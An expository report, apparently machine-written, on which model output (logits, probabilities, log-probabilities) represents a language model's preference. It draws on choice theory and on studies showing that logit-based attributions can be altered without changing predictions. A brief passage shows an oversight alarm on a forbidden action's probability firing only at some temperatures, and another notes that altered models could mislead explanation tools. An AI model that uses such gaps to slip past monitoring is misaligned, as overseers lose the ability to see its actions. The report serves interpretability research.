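# Logits, Probabilities or Log-Probabilities: Which Output Represents a Language Model's Preference?

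## What are logits, probabilities and log-probabilities?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the natural logarithm of a probability is a log-probability. Researchers also subtract one token's logit from another's to get a logit difference. All four quantities come from the same computation, and anyone who wants to say what a model prefers, explain why it gave an answer or monitor its behaviour has to choose one. The choice matters because a single change to a prompt or a model can raise one quantity and lower another.

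### From a prompt to a token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prompt "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. The network's logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Logits can be any real numbers, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by their total. The resulting probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

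A separate rule then selects the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Jurafsky and Martin note that text produced this way tends to be generic and repetitive, and that the same prompt always yields the same string. Sampling, the more common method, draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes up about one time in three. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the response is complete.

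An even smaller example is enough for most of what follows. A prompt lists three options, A, B and C, and asks for a single letter. The example assumes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for these letters and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

| Option | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
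| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The third column adds up to 11.107, and A's probability is 7.389 divided by 11.107. This calculation is simplified because it leaves out the other tokens. As Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the softmax gives some probability to every token with a finite logit, so a real model always has some chance of answering with something other than the offered letters. An experimenter can block the other tokens or measure how much probability goes to them.

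A log-probability of 0 would mean the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a normalising term, which is the same for every option but depends on all their logits. Here the term is the logarithm of 11.107, which is 2.41, and subtracting it from each logit gives the last column of the table.

Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of long texts become tiny. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 0.5 each give a product of about 0.001, while their log-probabilities add up to −6.93. Training also uses log-probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin define the loss at each position as minus the log-probability of the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

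In statistics, the "logit" of a probability p means its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In this report, as in other writing on language models, "logit" means the network's score. For option A, the log-odds would be about 0.69, while the network's score is 2.

### Logit differences and temperature

A's logit exceeds B's by 1, and e raised to that power is 2.72, which is the ratio of their probabilities, 0.665 to 0.245. A logit difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds between two options. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by 2.72. A's logit exceeds C's by 2 nats, so the odds of A over C are 7.39 to 1.

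The log-probabilities give the same answer, since −0.41 minus −1.41 is also 1. The normalising term is in both and cancels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses this cancellation to link the logit difference to training, since a correct token with a higher logit than a rival also has a lower loss. The cancellation also means that adding 5 to all three logits would leave every probability unchanged (shift invariance), and that C's logit does not affect the odds between A and B, which is the softmax's version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

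Temperature is a number by which the program divides every logit before applying the softmax. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become more concentrated, at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At 2 the probabilities are more even, at 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the token with the highest logit, and as it grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely (Buchanan and Foster). Users can often set the temperature, which changes the probabilities but not the network's own logits, so the same network with the same prompt can give A a probability of 0.665 at temperature 1 and 0.867 at temperature 0.5. Probabilities below are at temperature 1 unless stated otherwise.

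### What explanations, reward models and oversight tools do with the scores

Many methods for explaining a model produce an attribution, which divides credit for a single number among the words of the prompt or the internal parts of the network. That number is the explanation target. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) lists the target among five things that an attribution must specify before anyone can interpret it, and notes that two explanations of the same output token can have different targets, such as its logit and its probability.

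Papers differ in which output they explain. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) explains the average log-probability of the tokens in the original response when the logits are available. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), three methods explain the raw logit of the next word in a story, and a fourth, which erases parts of the input, explains that word's probability.

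*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies moral judgements inside language models, uses a logit difference. It adds up the probabilities of four approving tokens ("Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms), does the same for four disapproving ones, and subtracts the logarithm of the second total from the logarithm of the first. The reason given is that the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the test cases, and in that range even a real shift in the logits barely changes the probability. For example, if the logit of a token with probability 0.001 rises by 1 and the others stay the same, its probability rises only to about 0.0027, although its odds grow 2.72-fold. That change matters to someone studying how the network computes a judgement, but much less to someone who wants to know what the model will say.

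Developers train a reward model on human or AI judgements to give each response a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a small layer added to a language model turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Developers then train a second language model to write responses that score well, so the score stands in for people's approval. The score resembles a logit in that only the difference between two responses' scores has meaning under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models.

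An oversight tool is software that helps people check what a model is doing or is about to do. Some tools use only the text, while others use the scores behind it and have to reduce them to something a person or an automatic alarm can act on. Suppose that C in the running example is a forbidden action and that the alarm goes off when C's probability exceeds 0.1. With the same logits, C's probability is 0.090 at temperature 1 and 0.186 at temperature 2, so the alarm goes off only at temperature 2.

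### Three meanings of "preference"

In the plainest sense, a model prefers A to B if it tends to produce A rather than B. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, likewise use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and set aside whether models are conscious. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model pick one and carry it out. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

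Even a model's tendency to choose one option can look different depending on how one measures it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, added sentences to the descriptions of candidates that models had passed over, then recorded both the choice the model wrote and the probability of the candidate's letter when the model had to answer with one token. The two measures moved in the same direction in all six comparisons of what the added sentence said, but in opposite directions in four of the six comparisons of where it was placed.

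A more demanding sense of preference requires the choices to be coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) requires coherent preferences to be complete, meaning that the model either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Such a ranking can be written as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The numbers are partly arbitrary, because any rescaling that keeps the order describes the same ranking. The study tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, showing each pair in both orders, and found that the chance of a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% in the largest models. These were stated preferences about imagined outcomes, but Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models when the models had to do the tasks they picked.

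People also use "preference" to mean that getting the preferred thing would be good for the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) defines a "welfare subject" as anything whose life can go better or worse for it in a way that matters morally, and suggests that being one requires broadly consistent preferences. Consistency may be necessary for welfare, but it is weak evidence of welfare by itself. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they later chose, and acknowledges that stable results do not directly establish that models have welfare.

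*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a popular theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Such a disposition is a pattern of action across many circumstances, which is much more than a high score for one token after one prompt. Even if a model has such a desire, it remains open whether satisfying it would benefit the model, and choosing among logits, log-probabilities and probabilities can't settle that question. From here on, "preference" means a tendency to produce one output over another or a consistent ranking of outcomes.

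### One change, two opposite reports

For a single prompt at a fixed temperature, the logits, log-probabilities and probabilities all rank A, B and C in the same order. The three scores can lead to different conclusions about whether a change, such as rewording the prompt, switching off part of the network or training the model further, made the model favour A more.

Suppose the change adds 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's, and leaves C's unchanged. The logits are now 3, 3 and 0.

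| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's logit | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| A's log-probability | −0.41 | −0.72 | −0.31 |
| A's probability | 0.665 | 0.488 | −0.177 |
| A's logit minus B's | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A's logit minus C's | 2 | 3 | +1 |

A's term in the softmax has grown by a factor of 2.72, but the total has grown by a factor of 3.71, from 11.107 to 41.171, so A's share has shrunk. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) faces the same problem with a method that steers a model by adding a learned number to each token's logit. How much a given addition changes a token's probability depends on the preceding text, so the study interprets its additions by how much they shift the log-probabilities of the tokens the model produces.

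In the running example, the change appears to favour A if a tool tracks A's logit, but to work against A if it tracks A's probability, even though both calculations are correct. Logit differences do not settle the matter either, because A's logit fell relative to B's and rose relative to C's.

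## What can choice probabilities reveal about preferences?

Researchers with access to a language model's output scores can read its logits directly, whereas psychologists and economists who study people see only what people choose. Since the 1920s, they have worked out what such choices can show about underlying preferences. Their results apply to language models too, because the multinomial logit, the most widely used model of choice among several options, has the same formula as the softmax.

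### Luce's choice axiom

People often choose differently when they face the same options again, so some theories of choice give each option a probability. *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2019) defines a choice model as a collection of probability distributions, one for every set of options a person might face. A model of the choice among coffee, tea and milk must therefore also cover the choice between coffee and tea.

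In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule that connects these distributions. Write p(a, S) for the probability that the chooser picks option a from the option set S. If T is a smaller set inside S and contains a, Luce's choice axiom requires

p(a, S) = p(a, T) × p(T, S),

where p(T, S) is the probability that the choice from S falls anywhere in T. In the running example, A has probability 0.665, B has 0.245 and C has 0.090, so the choice falls on A or B with probability 0.910. The axiom holds if A's probability is 0.731 when only A and B are on offer, since 0.731 × 0.910 is 0.665. If A's probability in the smaller set were 0.6, the axiom would fail.

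When no probability is zero, the axiom is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds between two options are the same in every set that contains both. Here the odds of A over B are 2.72 to 1 in both the full set (0.665 to 0.245) and the pair (0.731 to 0.269).

Luce proved that if every option has some chance against every other and the axiom holds, there are numbers u(a), one for each option, such that

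p(a, S) = e^u(a) ÷ (the sum of e^u(b) over all options b in S).

Choice probabilities that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) follow the softmax formula, with the same numbers u for every option set. Conversely, any chooser who follows this formula satisfies IIA. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) derives the formula from IIA by taking any option z as a benchmark and letting u(a) be the logarithm of the odds of a over z. Under IIA, the odds of a over b equal the odds of a over z divided by the odds of b over z, or e^u(a) divided by e^u(b). The probabilities in any set are therefore proportional to these exponentials, so the probability of a is e^u(a) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all options in the set.

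Luce later called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, made that idea precise by allowing zero probabilities. They proved that a chooser obeys the axiom exactly when it behaves as if it first keeps only the options that are best according to a consistent ranking, then picks among those with softmax probabilities. This gives less support to reading logits as rational preferences than it might seem to, because one option ranks strictly above another only if the lower one has zero probability of being chosen over it. When every option has a positive probability, the ranking treats them all as equally good, and any difference between the probabilities of A and B comes from random tie-breaking.

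Many programs that run language models sample only from the few tokens with the highest logits, which gives every other token a probability of zero. If a program keeps only the top two tokens, A and B, then C has a probability of zero. If A is blocked, C enters the top two and has a probability of 0.269 against B. The odds of B over C fall from infinite to 2.72 even though the logits of B and C have not changed, so this way of sampling violates the axiom.

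### Levels, differences and scale

In the derivation above, the utilities depend on the benchmark. With C as the benchmark they are 2, 1 and 0, and with A they are 0, −1 and −2, although both sets give the same probabilities. This is shift invariance, and the proof takes two lines. Add any constant c to every utility, and a's probability becomes

e^(u(a) + c) ÷ Σ e^(u(b) + c) = (e^c × e^u(a)) ÷ (e^c × Σ e^u(b))

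= e^u(a) ÷ Σ e^u(b).

At a given temperature, choice probabilities determine utilities up to an added constant. Two sets of utilities that give the same probabilities also give the same log-odds between every two options, so each pair of options has the same difference in utility in both sets. A chooser who likes all three options can therefore behave identically to one who dislikes all three. Offering "none of these" as a fourth option would show how A compares with taking nothing, but this is also only a difference in utility, so it wouldn't show how good or bad taking nothing is.

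Choice probabilities cannot separate the scale of utilities from temperature. The softmax divides each utility by the temperature T, so doubling every utility and T leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 2. Strong preferences with a lot of randomness are therefore indistinguishable from weak preferences with little randomness. Researchers usually remove the ambiguity by setting T to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit for utility.

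| Quantity | Do choices that follow Luce's axiom determine it? |
|---|---|
| The level of A's utility | No |
| Whether A's utility is higher than B's | Yes |
| The difference between A's and B's utilities | Only once someone fixes the temperature |
| That difference divided by the temperature | Yes, it is the log-odds of A over B |
| The A–B difference as a multiple of the B–C difference | Yes |

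A language model's sampling temperature is a known setting, so an observer can multiply the log-odds by it to recover the logit differences. These differences still aren't comparable between models. If model A's logits are twice model B's, sampling from A at temperature 2 produces the same distribution over text as sampling from B at temperature 1. A's larger logit differences make its choices more consistent than B's when both use the same temperature, but they don't show that A has stronger preferences in any sense beyond that consistency.

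A high choice probability can also reflect a fixed bias towards an option, such as a habit of picking whatever comes first. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) study a softmax in which each option's score is its utility divided by a noise level, plus a bias. The noise level falls as the chooser gets more time. With no time, only the bias affects the choice, and with unlimited time the chooser always picks the option with the highest utility. If the log-odds of A over B are 0.2 with no time and 1 after ten seconds, bias accounts for 0.2 of the 1 and utility for 0.8. Changing a language model's sampling temperature cannot separate the two, because the temperature divides the whole logit, including any bias.

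### Where the randomness comes from

Luce's axiom restricts choice probabilities without explaining why choices vary. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had offered an explanation in 1927, in what economists now call a random utility model. Each option has a fixed utility, random noise raises or lowers it on each occasion, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed that the noise was normally distributed, but he did so tentatively and suggested trying other distributions (Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*).

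The noise that produces the softmax has a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail towards high values. The probability that the noise falls below x is e^(−e^(−x)). Heckman's derivation relies on two properties of this distribution. First, the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing A over B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))), which is the softmax for two options. Second, the highest of several independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, so a choice among many options reduces to a choice between one option and the best of the rest.

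In the running example, the best of B and C behaves like a single option with utility ln(e^1 + e^0), or 1.31. A's utility is 0.69 higher, so the two-option formula gives A a probability of 0.665, as before. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) brought this model into economics, where it became a standard way to estimate preferences from choices.

Assuming normal noise instead of Gumbel noise barely changes the predicted choice probabilities. Suppose someone picks A over B and B over C 73.1% of the time each. They would then pick A over C 88.1% of the time with independent Gumbel noise and 89.1% with independent normal noise. An experimenter would need several thousand trials to tell the two kinds of noise apart.

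Even the relative size of two utility gaps depends on what one assumes about noise. Suppose the favourite wins 73.1% of the time in one pair of options and 99.9% of the time in another. The utility gap in the second pair is 6.9 times as large as in the first under Gumbel noise, but only 5.0 times as large under normal noise. Changing the unit of utility does not remove this discrepancy.

Choices among three or more options narrow down the possible noise distributions. Yellott proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom for both pairs and triples. Under the same assumptions, he showed that only Gumbel noise guarantees a weaker condition, namely that duplicating every option equally leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. For example, the chance of choosing coffee should arguably be the same whether the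 options are one coffee, one tea and one milk or ten identical servings of each. The highest of ten independent Gumbel variables has the same distribution as a single one, shifted upwards, so each drink's best total rises by the same amount on average and varies as much as before. With normal noise, each drink's best total varies less as the number of copies grows, so the probability of choosing the favourite drink would approach 1.

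This argument assumes that the noise is independent across options, which choices alone cannot establish. Adding the same random amount to every option's total doesn't change which option is chosen, but it makes the noise correlated and changes its distribution. Yellott concludes that without this assumption, the distribution cannot be recovered from choices.

In a language model, the randomness has a known source, a random number generator. A program can sample from the softmax by adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. In that sense, the logit is exactly the fixed part of a random utility model, and the Gumbel noise is the random part. But this describes the sampling program, and it isn't evidence that the network holds a stable evaluation of each option and perceives it with Gumbel errors.

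Training fits the model's probabilities to the text, and the logits take whatever values produce those probabilities through the softmax. If developers replaced the softmax with a function based on normal noise, training on the same text would push the probabilities towards the same frequencies but the scores towards different values. Calling the logit the model's utility therefore relies on an assumption about noise that comes from the choice of output function.

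### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to IIA concerns options that resemble each other. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, trace it to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* credit Debreu with an example in which someone is equally likely to choose a trip to Rome or a trip to Paris. They always prefer Paris plus one dollar to Paris alone, but a dollar hardly matters compared with the difference between the cities, so they are still about equally likely to choose Rome or Paris plus a dollar.

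Luce's rule cannot produce this pattern. Under the rule, the odds of choosing Paris plus a dollar over Rome equal the odds of choosing it over plain Paris times the odds of choosing plain Paris over Rome. If the person takes the extra dollar 99 times out of 100 and chooses evenly between plain Paris and Rome, those odds are 99 × 1, so the rule predicts that a dollar raises the chance of choosing Paris over Rome from 50% to 99%. The rule fails because it uses one number per option to represent both how much better one option is and how easily the chooser can tell that it is better.

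In McFadden's version, a commuter chooses a car or a red bus with probability 1/2 each. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour.

| Options | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Odds of car over red bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and red bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| Blue bus added, Luce's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue bus added, colour doesn't matter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |

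When a blue bus is added, Luce's rule keeps the odds of the car over the red bus at 1. The two buses must have the same probability, so each of the three options gets 1/3. The car's share therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. With ten colours of bus, the car's share would be 1/11. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would more sensibly keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

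Switching to normal noise does not help. If all three options have the same utility and independent noise from the same distribution, each must be chosen a third of the time by symmetry. The problem is the assumption of independence, because whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, also makes the blue bus attractive. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with correlated normal noise.

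Economists also use the nested logit, which groups similar options. Its parameter σ reflects how strongly the noise within a group is correlated. With equal utilities, Heckman's formula gives the car a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(1−σ)), which is 1/3 when σ is 0, 0.41 when σ is 0.5, and close to 1/2 as σ approaches 1.

Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, replaced the single score per option with a set of features, or aspects, each with its own weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share do not affect the choice.

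Suppose the car and bus aspects each have a weight of 1, and each colour has a weight of 0.01. The total weight is 2.02, so the commuter selects the car aspect, and therefore the car, with probability 1 ÷ 2.02, or 0.495. If the commuter selects the bus aspect, both buses remain and the commuter chooses between them by colour. Each bus therefore has an overall probability of about 0.25.

The model also handles Debreu's trips. For two options, it gives the same result as an earlier formula by Frank Restle, presented in the slides *Heuristic Choice Models*. In that formula, only the aspects that one option has and the other lacks affect the choice. Paris plus a dollar has every aspect of Paris as well as the dollar, so the probability of choosing it over Paris alone is 1. Adding a dollar with a weight of 0.01 raises the probability of choosing Paris over Rome only from 0.5 to about 0.502.

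IIA still has practical advantages. A researcher can use it to estimate preferences from a few option sets and predict choices in others, including sets with a new product. Many failures also disappear if the researcher counts both buses as one option. For language models, the researcher must decide whether "Yes" and "yes" are two options or one. *Rule vs. Consequence* treated them as one by pooling its approving tokens, so approval could not look weaker because it was split between spellings. Similar options can also cause problems for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry model, which is Luce's rule for pairs.

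### One prompt or several

A softmax over a language model's vocabulary guarantees that the model satisfies IIA and shares the commuter's odd behaviour only while the logits stay fixed. Any set of positive probabilities over one fixed option set can be written as a softmax by using the logarithm of each probability as its logit. For example, the sensible commuter's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are the softmax of −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. A softmax can therefore always fit the answers from a single prompt, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has stable utilities.

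Suppose a prompt offers a car and a red bus, and the network gives both a logit of 1, so each has probability 1/2. A second prompt adds a blue bus. Because the input text is different, the network computes new logits, 1 for the car and 0.31 for each bus, which give probabilities of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. The probabilities in each prompt are an exact softmax of that prompt's logits, yet the odds of the car over the red bus have doubled. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails across the two prompts because the red bus's logit fell relative to the car's when the option set changed.

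If a program takes the logits from the second prompt, blocks "blue bus" and recomputes the softmax, the odds of the car over the red bus stay at 2 to 1, because removing one option from a softmax never changes the odds between the others. Testing how the network responds to the smaller set requires a new prompt that leaves out the blue bus.

The arithmetic applies to the choice of one token, and longer answers can behave differently even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the model first writes "car" or "bus", and after "bus" writes "red" or "blue", with equal probability at each step. The complete answers then have probabilities of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. If the program blocks "blue" at the second step, the red bus gets all the probability of "bus", and the odds of the car over the red bus fall from 2 to 1. The whole answers therefore violate IIA, even though the model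 uses a softmax at each step. This violation is sensible because the first token groups the buses together, as a nested logit would.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm worked out which collections of option sets can reveal a violation of Luce's rule. The options must form a cycle, a chain in which each option appears in a set with the next and the last appears in a set with the first, and the cycle must use more than one set. Luce's rule requires the product of the choice probabilities around the cycle to be the same in both directions. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731, and A beats C with probability 0.75. The product is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.25, or 0.134, in one direction and 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.75, or 0.054, in the other, so no set of utilities fits these probabilities. The products would be equal if A beat C with probability 0.881.

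Without such a cycle, Luce's rule fits any data. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give the example of a "star" design, common in economics and psychology, in which the experimenter compares each option only with the same reference option. A researcher could ask a language model to compare each of a hundred outcomes with one reference outcome and calculate utilities for them all, whatever the model answered. Adding a direct comparison between two of the hundred would make the rule testable.

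Option sets also limit which utilities a researcher can compare. If one prompt offers A and B and another offers C and D, the choices determine the utility difference within each pair but not between A and C, because each pair has its own arbitrary constant. A third prompt offering B and D puts all four options on one scale, and Luce's rule then predicts the choice between A and C. That prediction can be wrong, so offering A and C together tests the rule. When removing an option from a language model's prompt, the tester also has to keep the wording, order and letters of the remaining options the same where possible. Otherwise the odds may change because an option moved from second place to first, rather than because of the removal itself.

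## Can a single logit be explained on its own?

Because of shift invariance, the size of one logit alone gives no information about what a model will choose. Most explanation methods track how a logit changes with the input, so adding a constant to all the logits doesn't affect them. But if the amount added varies with the input, it can completely change the explanation of any single logit, even though it still cancels in the softmax.

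### Adding a function of the input

Many attribution methods start from a gradient, which measures how fast an output changes with small changes to each part of the input. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a class such as "dog", where researchers display the gradients as a heatmap over the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that a logit's gradient can take any form while the classifier's predictions stay the same.

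Write f_i(x) for the logit of class i when the input is x. Choose any smooth function g that turns an input into a single number, and build a second network whose logits are

f_i(x) + g(x), for every class i.

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because g(x) is a single number for any given input x. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change either. But the gradient of each logit with respect to the input changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

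Suppose an input has two features, u and v, which both equal 1. In the original network, the logits of A, B and C are 2u, u and 0, so v has no effect. The altered network adds 5v − 2u to all three.

| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B and C | 2u, u, 0 | 5v, 5v − u, 5v − 2u |
| Their values when u and v are 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
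| Gradient of A's logit | 2 for u, 0 for v | 0 for u, 5 for v |
| Gradient of A's logit minus B's | 1 for u, 0 for v | 1 for u, 0 for v |

A's logit is explained by u in the original network and by v in the altered one. But both networks give the same probabilities for every input, and v has no effect on them. The alteration adds the same amount to every logit, so it cancels in the logit difference. The gradients of the logit difference and of the probabilities are therefore the same in both networks.

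Explanations based on probabilities also have a weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient a great deal. For example, a wave of height 0.001 that oscillates fast enough can add 10 to the slope. This changes the predictions slightly and requires a very jagged function, whereas the logit shift works with a smooth function and changes no predictions.

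### A false heatmap from an unchanged classifier

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such an alteration to VGG19, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They applied Grad-CAM to the network, a popular explanation method that uses the gradients of a class's score to weight the activity in a late layer. It produces a coarse heatmap of the image regions that count towards the class.

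The last pooling layer of VGG19 roughly preserves the layout of the picture. Lerma and Lucas multiplied the total activity at the layer's top-left position by 10 and added the result to every logit. This did not change the network's probabilities for any picture. The heatmaps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog moved to the upper left corner when the logit was the explanation target, but did not change when the probability was the target. These three pictures show that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs.

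Further training would not remove the false heatmap, because the added number has no effect on the loss and so produces no error signal. Lerma and Lucas add that someone could alter a model in a public repository this way to undermine confidence in it, and that users would struggle to notice because the outputs stay the same.

A strange heatmap can also reveal a real fault. If every training photograph of a horse carries a watermark, a classifier may learn to recognise the watermark, and a good heatmap will highlight it. Lerma and Lucas's altered network has no such fault, because it uses the same parts of the picture as before.

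The same freedom can defeat attempts to train networks with explanations. Some developers penalise a classifier during training when its heatmap falls on the background instead of the object. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) studies HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and proves that its heatmap for a single logit can shift by any pattern while the predictions stay fixed. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving the heatmap, without making the classifier rely less on the background. The paper instead proposes explaining why the network favours one class over another.

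### Why logit heatmaps often look sensible

Nobody adds arbitrary functions to most classifiers, and their logit heatmaps often pick out the object that a person would point to. Srinivas and Fleuret offer a hypothesis about why. A classifier estimates the probability of each class given a picture, but one can also read its logits as a model of the pictures themselves. Define the probability density of picture x together with class i as

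p(x, i) = e^f_i(x) ÷ Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Dividing p(x, i) by its sum over all classes gives the probability of class i given x, and the result is the softmax. On this reading, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows which changes would make the picture more typical of pictures of dogs.

A logit is the log-probability plus the normalising term. In this implicit model, the log-probability describes which class the picture belongs to, and the normalising term describes how common such a picture is. Adding g(x) changes only the normalising term, which ordinary training on labels does not constrain. The hypothesis is that logit heatmaps look sensible because training nevertheless brings the implicit model close to the real distribution of pictures.

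To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which pushes the gradients of the implicit model towards those of the real distribution. A second used an opposite training term, and a third discouraged large logit gradients. To measure the quality of each implicit model, they started from random pictures, changed them to raise a chosen class's logit, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the class.

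| Version | Accuracy | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels that each version's gradients ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy remained. The score-matched and gradient-penalised versions did best, and the version trained with the opposite term did worst. This supports the claim that a better implicit model produces better logit heatmaps.

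The evidence that ordinary training produces a good implicit model is weaker. The ordinary classifier assigned higher density to noisy pictures than to real ones. The share of recognised pictures was also sensitive to the settings of score matching, ranging from 40.72% to 85.64% among score-matched versions with accuracy above 70%. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary networks would acquire a good implicit model, and why the gradient penalty worked better than score matching itself.

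Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, later gave an explanation for why the gradients of classifiers trained to resist small disturbances look meaningful to people. If a classifier's output changes less when a picture moves away from natural pictures than when it moves among them, its gradients mostly follow directions in which natural pictures vary.

Even if the hypothesis is right, a sensible heatmap may not show why the classifier chose one class over another. Fur might raise the logits of "dog" and "wolf" equally. A heatmap for the "dog" logit would then highlight the fur, because fur makes a picture more typical of dogs, although it doesn't help the classifier tell dogs from wolves. In another of Srinivas and Fleuret's tests, gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised versions identified the ordinary classifier's unimportant pixels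 better than its own gradients did. Heatmaps may therefore score well on the test partly because they find the object, whichever network they come from.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. For tests that delete pixels, they also recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in a logit measures how typical the altered picture is under the implicit model. Their experiments used only small pictures. For a language model, the implicit model would describe which prompts typically precede a given token, and there is little reason to assume that training on next tokens makes that description accurate.

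### Offsets without tampering

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas) points out that two ordinary training runs could produce networks with the same output probabilities near a given input but very different logit gradients. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this freedom can matter in a common design, where developers freeze a large trained network and train only a small classifier, called a probe, on top. A linear probe has one list of weights per class and computes each logit by multiplying the weights by the frozen network's activations and adding up the products. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights shifts all the logits for a picture by an equal amount, which varies from picture to picture. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so infinitely many probes have the same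 loss, and the loss provides no basis for choosing among them.

Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent probes and explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They combined pictures of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive credit for a class fell on that class's picture. The share was 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other, although their predictions were identical.

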